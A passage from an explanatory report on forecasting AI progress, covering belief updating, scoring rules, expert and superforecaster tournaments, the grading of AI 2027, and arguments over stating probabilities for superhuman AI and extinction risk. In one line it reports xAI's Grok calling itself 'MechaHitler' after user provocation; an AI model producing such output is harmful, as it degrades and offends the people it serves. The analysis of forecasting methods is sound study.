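A 10% chance that the study is flawed has a large effect because the cautious model gave the true acceleration such a low probability. Under that model, a flawed study explains the result almost as well as a rare event does. The result should also raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the study is flawed, for example from 30% to 58%. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, so they can reasonably put that chance lower than an outsider can.

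Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed METR's report, noting that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa also argued in METR's *Notes* that an eightfold rise in the code merged by each Anthropic contributor implied that individual researchers were more than twice as productive. A forecaster who had taken all of this into account by October would have been less surprised in November. Still, she had good reason to discount a company's claims about itself. An independent study that supported those claims could justifiably move her from the 50% row of the table to the 10% row, which raises her chance of a SAR in 2027 from 28% to 42%.

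### Whether the forecasts move too much

A rational forecaster's present credence equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the example without measurement error, she has a 9.2% chance of seeing the acceleration and moving to 65%, and a 90.8% chance of not seeing it and moving to 15%. The weighted average is 20%, her starting credence. If she expected next month's evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

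By this standard, Lifland's older forecasts look worse than his recent changes of direction. His median for TED-AI was 2060 in 2021 and moved earlier with each revision, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. He says that in 2021 he adjusted for a bias towards early dates among people who work on AI, and that by 2022 he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He may have had a run of genuine surprises or moved too little each time.

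Medians are a poor way to test this, however, because the rule applies to credence in a fixed claim, and a median can drift predictably. Take the lognormal forecast from earlier, with a median of four years. If two years pass without the milestone, the median moves to about five and a half years after the original forecast date, and the forecaster knew from the start that there was a 76% chance of this. Her credence that the milestone will arrive within the original four years falls from 50% to 34%. In the other 24% of cases, the milestone arrives early and her credence rises to 100%, so her average credence across all cases is still 50%. A forecaster can therefore expect to push back her median for a while without making a mistake.

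*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), presents a test for credences that move too much. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty at credence p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she follows a question until its answer is known, her expected total movement therefore equals the uncertainty at her starting credence. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without getting closer to an answer will, on average, exceed this.

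Suppose a forecaster's credence in TED-AI before 2028 goes from 40% to 20% and then to 50%, which is roughly what Kokotajlo's published figures suggest. The movement so far is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and her uncertainty has risen from 0.24 to 0.25. If she stays at 50% until she learns the answer, the last step adds 0.25. Her total movement will be 0.38, compared with the 0.24 expected at the start.

That is more movement than average, but it doesn't show that she was irrational. The test concerns averages, and rational forecasters often move more or less than expected on a single question. The rule alone allows up to a 63% chance (0.24 ÷ 0.38) of total movement of 0.38 or more. The true probability could be much lower, but finding it would require knowing what evidence she might have received. Her path could also come from one mistaken step, such as the correction of a bug, followed by a sensible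 response to METR.

A fair test needs many forecasts of fixed claims, each with a deadline, and the claims should concern different events. If a hundred people forecast the same SAR, all may revise after reading the same METR report, and their hundred paths will provide little more evidence than one.

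## Whether forecasters of AI can be shown to be calibrated

Forecasters have made hundreds of dated predictions about AI that someone has since checked, on test scores, revenue, risk ratings and the like. None concerned a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because nobody has built one. Forecasters have underestimated progress on test scores more often than they have overestimated it, but this doesn't show that their dates for superhuman AI are too late.

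### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and result, averaged over all the questions. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores are proper, and lower is better for both.

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Ann gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Ben studies the clouds and gives 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half. It rains on 40 of the 50 days he gave 80%, and on 10 of the 50 days he gave 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Cara sorts the days exactly as Ben does but gives 99% and 1%, so she is overconfident.

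| Forecaster | Chances given | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 99% or 1% | No | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Ann, who knows only that it rains half the time, gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Ben and Cara each improve on that by 0.09 because they separate wetter days from drier ones, and the rates of rain in their two groups are 30 points above and below the average (0.3² = 0.09). Cara then loses 0.036 of that improvement because her forecasts are 19 points too extreme (0.19²). Her penalty is much larger under the logarithmic score. On 20 days she had given a 1% chance to what happened, which adds a penalty of 4.6 each time, and a single miss at 0% would have made her score infinite. So she beats Ann on the Brier score but loses to her on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic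 score makes sense when false certainty does serious harm. A farmer who covers his hay whenever the chance of rain is above 10% would leave it uncovered on all of Cara's 1% days, and it would rain on a fifth of them.

Forecasters usually give an interval for a quantity such as a benchmark score, and we can test their calibration by counting how often the truth falls outside it. About two results in ten should fall outside a set of 80% intervals. Overconfident people make their intervals too narrow, a habit that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has tried to expose with a public AI forecasting exercise. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked five of his own forecasts, though not all of their deadlines had passed. By his count, three were within his intervals and two were much too slow. Five questions can't show whether he was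 overconfident, because if these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

Forecasters can't be shown to be calibrated unless they give probabilities. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months, or someone overthrows the government. We will know by May 2027 whether this has happened, but nobody will be able to score the forecast. Mother Jones reports it without a probability, and "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

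### An event that can happen only once

The first SAR will arrive once or never, so nobody can build up a record of predicting it. Even if a forecaster publishes a separate probability for each year from 2027 to 2050, a single arrival date would settle all 24 forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues see this as a basic obstacle to judging forecasts of AGI. They also warn that good calibration on precise, short-term questions about benchmarks may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, professional forecasters lack expertise in AI, and there are no data on which group's dates for AGI deserve more weight.

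Past predictions of human-level AI are the closest thing to a track record for AI forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 of them from between 1950 and 2012, and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions" (quoted in Sarma et al.). This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it. It is weaker evidence about current forecasters who publish probabilities and precise definitions, because most of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets.

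Such a record is also lopsided, because until human-level AI exists, the only predicted dates that can have failed are those that were too early. A prediction of 2150, for example, can't be shown wrong yet, even if it is far too late. A list of failed dates will therefore make forecasters seem to predict too early, even if half of them predicted too late.

### What people say when asked for a date

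AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, so some change was reasonable, but the labour forecast was never very firm if it could move by 48 years in one year.

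Answers also depend on how the question is worded. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. A respondent with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both, but the framing can shift the median by the ten to fifteen years mentioned earlier, so many respondents probably make up their dates on the spot.

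An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a subtler problem with wording. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later pick each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had no good option.

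The meaning of the answers also caused confusion. A forecaster who thinks 20% of the panel will pick "rapid" hasn't given rapid progress a 20% chance. She may be sure progress will be moderate and expect a fifth of her colleagues to misjudge it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics raised this problem.

The panel's best-known figure is its experts' median forecast of 2050 for AGI, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' median was 2047. In April and May 2026, the institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50%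 by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It reaches 50% when the chance given the assumption reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the experts' figures. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but the experts' median without the assumption is clearly later than 2050.

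The definition is also demanding. The AI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. A SAR that its makers didn't release commercially wouldn't count. A footnote to the same post describes the target differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. So a median of 2050 doesn't directly contradict a forecast of a SAR in 2027, although definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

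A single median also doesn't show how unsure the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, updates its medians continuously. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecast of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five, even on a definition that includes robotics. Counted from 2025, that would put AGI around 2030. But on 26 July 2026 the site's median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has the stricter definition. The forecast date for the stricter definition was apparently about two years later than before, while AI test scores were exceeding most forecasts.

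### Tournaments with known answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity and asked them 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI's results on tests of mathematics (MATH and the International Mathematical Olympiad), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

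| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. AI in general improved faster than expected, which probably explains all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One piece favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the four results are independent.

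Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. They did not underestimate technological progress in general. Both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

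Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute's newer panel has made the same kind of error about AI. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a note under the post explains that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2's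 five correct answers were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who forecast AI's progress a year ahead. Most joined through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that this would end extremely badly above 10%.

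| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

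Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The largest error was in revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But even with an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion and the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still far too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. This can happen whenever the company being forecast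 also decides the result.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* does not attach probabilities to the details of its scenario, so grading it tests the pace of progress it predicted, not its calibration. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For instance, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%.

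The overall result depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, from which Lifland and Kokotajlo took their headline figure of 65%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the less flattering figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they thought a poor guide to AI's abilities. That is a sensible reason, and they published the spreadsheet so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the average.

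In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to roughly 70–90%. They had also dropped old predictions from the evaluation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. There is a case for dropping predictions about 2025, since they are little help in judging how fast AI is moving in August 2026. But the change makes it harder to tell how much of the increase came from AI progress and how much from using a different set of questions.

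Someone who grades their own work has to make many such choices:

- **Which prediction counts.** METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that readers had seen on the website.
- **Whether the starting point can change.** The forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this accounts for most of the very low score on that measure, and that he wasn't sure how best to handle it.
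- **Whether the question was a good one.** The worst miss in August was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.
- **What to do with vague predictions.** The story said that AI in normal use would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters listed this as a possible counterexample but couldn't decide whether it counted, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

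They didn't make all of these choices in their own favour, and they recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, although it does in the story, and the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, instead of three to nine. Still, a fair-minded grader could have reported anything from 58% to 90%. *AI 2027* would be easier to grade if it had been published with fixed grading rules. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, goes some way towards this by stating what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade.

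The group's dates are harder to score than the story because, until August 2026, it was unclear whether they allowed for a government slowdown. Some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. If a slowdown comes, people could read the older dates as forecasts that allowed for it or as forecasts that applied only without one.

### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and their errors vary with the kind of question. The AI figures in this table come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (Todd, Epoch AI and the AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent claims.

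| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | Too slow |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | An apparent solution in September 2026, not yet validated | Probably too slow |
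| 421 forecasters: 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem in 2025 | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | It didn't | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Too fast |

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's test scores and revenue would rise, and to overestimate how quickly AI would replace people or change public opinion. Naam adds an important example of overestimation by comparing forecasts with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work inside OpenAI. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

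Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. If the September proof holds up, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

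The success rate depends on which forecasts are counted. The AI Forecast Ledger lists one success among five settled forecasts, and the other four all predicted faster progress than occurred. But it deliberately picks the loudest claims, which rarely include predictions that little will happen. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Grading every prediction avoids the selection problem, but the predictions had no probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could mean good judgement about bold claims or poor judgement about safe ones.

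Todd's scorecard is biased in the opposite direction. If a forecast for a rising quantity is too low, it is proved wrong as soon as the quantity passes it, perhaps years before the deadline, whereas a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Checking forecasts early therefore finds more that were too low. This bias doesn't fully explain Todd's results, because some of the misses were enormous, but it is a reason to give more weight to the survey for 2025, which was scored after its deadline and found errors in both directions.

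Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. That works for some predictions about coding, but it is too generous to Musk, whose claim was about AI overtaking every human.

### From short forecasts to long ones

If a forecaster underestimated AI's test scores, whether she should now expect superhuman AI sooner depends on why she chose her date. Suppose she expected a SAR in 2045 because she thought AI would improve slowly on tests of programming and mathematics. She was wrong about that and should bring her date forward. Another forecaster may also say 2045, but because he thinks research depends on judgement that these tests don't measure. He might have predicted the scores perfectly. If he gave the results a 70% chance and a rival who expects a SAR sooner gave them 80%, the results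 favour the rival's view by only eight to seven.

Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example of such a disagreement. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the year.

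The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar connection in its 2022 tournament by comparing people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Asking the best short-term forecasters therefore can't settle the argument about long-term danger.

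Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, has tested forecasts over much longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead, at least for some slow processes. A weapons programme takes years and depends on things a specialist can study, such as reactors and alliances. An intelligence explosion would be a sudden acceleration, and success in forecasting slow processes is little evidence that anyone can predict one.

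Better evidence would come from questions closer to the event, such as how much AI is speeding up research. If METR's November estimate is right, the AI Futures Project's August model badly underestimated this speedup, although critics usually accuse the project of predicting progress that is too fast. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

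## Whether to state probabilities at all, and how broad they should be

Nobody can yet show that they are good at forecasting superhuman AI. Some critics conclude that forecasters should stop giving governments probabilities for it, because the numbers are guesses that look like measurements. Toby Ord accepts giving probabilities but thinks most people should spread them over many more years.

### The case against the numbers

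In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against numerical probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They objected only to basing public policy on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by pointing to her own good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction.

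Estimating a probability by induction requires past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Picking a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

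Deducing the probability of an event requires a theory. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though they have never seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size rises. Nobody has a comparable theory of invention and politics. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation.

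That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the numbers are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

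They have stated this view with varying force. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes and criticises, calls the idea of estimating such a probability "not meaningful". The essay is milder and accepts that better evidence could one day make such forecasts usable. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) adds that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, so nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would help or harm. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) allows that precaution is sometimes warranted, but says that it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened.

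### How much of this applies to dates

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a milestone, and Narayanan and Kapoor are in favour of forecasting milestones. They think that if someone has predicted several milestones well, we have some reason to trust her about the next. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

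Their three objections all apply to a date for a SAR, but less strongly than to a probability of extinction. Forecasters can study how scores on dozens of AI tests have risen, but they have no earlier case of a technology taking over its own research. The AI Futures Model and its rivals derive dates from stated assumptions, and critics can check each step, but nobody has tested the equations the way physicists have tested theirs. A good record of predicting test scores is evidence that a forecaster can predict a SAR only if the tests measure what research requires.

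Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, reliably telling which forecaster is better takes about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

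This goes too far. In their example only one question in a hundred is about a rare event, so the exaggeration hardly affects the total score. Suppose a forecaster instead gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none happened, that would be good evidence that she exaggerates. But it is hard to find 300 disasters comparable to losing control of AI. The argument doesn't apply to someone who gives a SAR a 50% chance by 2029, because she isn't forecasting a rare event.

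### Deciding without a number

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if a SAR arrived by 2029. A government that weighs expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the chance of a SAR by then were below 1%.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever rough, disputed probabilities experts can supply. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large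 trials that could settle the question, but anyone deciding whether to launch would have wanted to know that these engineers thought the risk was a thousand times higher than the official target.

However, the reply proves less than it seems to. A refusal implies at most that the probability is below some ceiling, and only if the government was weighing expected costs. A jury may acquit a man it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, so an acquittal doesn't show that the jury thinks he is probably innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, whatever the expected costs.

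Price and his opponents disagree about which side should bear the heavier burden of proof. Price puts it on those who dismiss the risk of catastrophe, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. His opponents put it on those who want restrictions. Price's rule seems right for deciding what to investigate and prepare for, since weak evidence can justify those steps. His opponents' rule has more force when a government is deciding what to forbid, which requires stronger evidence.

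One reader of the 2024 essay asked why uncertainty didn't also count against its own conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. They have arguments for this, such as the danger of depending on a few companies, but "likely" is a probability judgement that they can't support with a reference class or a tested theory either. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects their attempt to separate "speculative" risks from other risks.

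Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that people tend to repeat a probability without the reasons behind it. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their evidence and method with every probability, which is hard to object to.

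Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for, instead of arguing about precise probabilities. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This avoids much pointless argument, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough.

### Giving a range

A forecaster who can't choose between 10% and 50% can give that range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says that the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, instead of committing to 40%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The range reflects how much the evaluator knows and should narrow as she learns more.

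Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 at 10–50%, and suppose an unprepared country would lose 100 units of value if it arrived. Three available measures would each prevent the whole loss, but at different costs.

| Cost of the measure | Expected benefit at 10% | Expected benefit at 50% | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | Yes, at every probability in the range |
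| 40 | 10 | 50 | Only if the probability is above 40% |
| 70 | 10 | 50 | No, at every probability in the range |

Two of the three decisions are the same anywhere in the range, so further argument about the exact number wouldn't change them. The middle one depends on where in the range the probability falls. A single estimate of 30% would rule that measure out, but only by relying on precision the forecaster doesn't have.

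She could add a rule for such cases, such as "maximin", which an article in Lawfare describes as choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 100 without the middle measure and 40 with it, so under maximin she would buy it. But she would also buy the measure that costs 70, which isn't worth its price at any probability in the range. Because maximin ignores probabilities, its defenders usually reserve it for risks that aren't trivial, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough probability.

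Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 67%. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the probability is 33%. If each hidden face is instead as likely as not to have a star, the probability is 42%. You can't tell from the visible faces which assumption is right, and someone who reports only "33%" has made the first one without saying so.

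The method has a problem when an analyst has to combine several experts' judgments. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

| What the experts meant by the other 85% and 80% | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
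| "I don't know" | 32% | 100% |
| "It won't happen" (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| "It won't happen" (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. His extra questions are still worth asking, because "25%" could mean that an expert has strong evidence on both sides or almost none. A government might act at once in the first case but pay for more research in the second. But ranges are hard to score, because someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" will never be wrong.

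*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper problem that, for advanced AI, nobody can even list the events that need probabilities. This is a strong objection to a forecast of everything AI might do to us, but a much weaker one to a forecast of when a SAR will arrive, since the possible answers are a particular year or never.

### Ord's argument for broad distributions

Ord, in Forethought, starts his argument from the fact that well-informed people have disagreed about dates for years. In early 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems would amount to a new country of geniuses "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. But the gap has been closing. Between 2023 and early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates later and Erdil moved his earlier.

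The next premise is that nobody has strong grounds for discounting everyone else's views. To hold a narrow forecast, you have to think it very unlikely that anyone who disagrees with you sees the matter more clearly. But Ord says that someone who is your equal in knowledge and judgement will see it more clearly about half the time. Many of those who disagree also come from other fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

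Finally, many of these people hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Epoch AI collected the leading estimates of when AI would transform the world, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. That year, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Amodei's near-certainty about 2030 is an exception. Some of the others may have widened their forecasts out of respect for people who disagreed with them. If so, anyone who widens their own forecast because other people's are broad may be counting the same disagreement twice.

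Ord's own forecast, as of early 2026, was for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a more demanding event than a SAR. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126, and he gave the event about a 1 in 5 chance of happening within five years. The two conditions could be met years apart, so the date is a little vague. Ord compares this to climbing a mountain through cloud. The hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they can plan for it from below, and later they will all agree that they are above it.

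### Averaging people who disagree

The simplest way to respect other people's views is to average them. If three forecasters put the chance of a SAR by 2030 at 60%, 30% and 5%, the average is (60 + 30 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 32%.

There is a good mathematical reason to average the forecasts. If the SAR arrives by 2030, the three forecasters' Brier scores average 0.52, while the averaged forecast of 32% scores 0.47 (lower is better). If it doesn't arrive, the corresponding scores are 0.15 and 0.10. The averaged forecast is better by 0.05 either way, and it must beat the forecasters' average score whenever they disagree. It may not beat the best forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that is.

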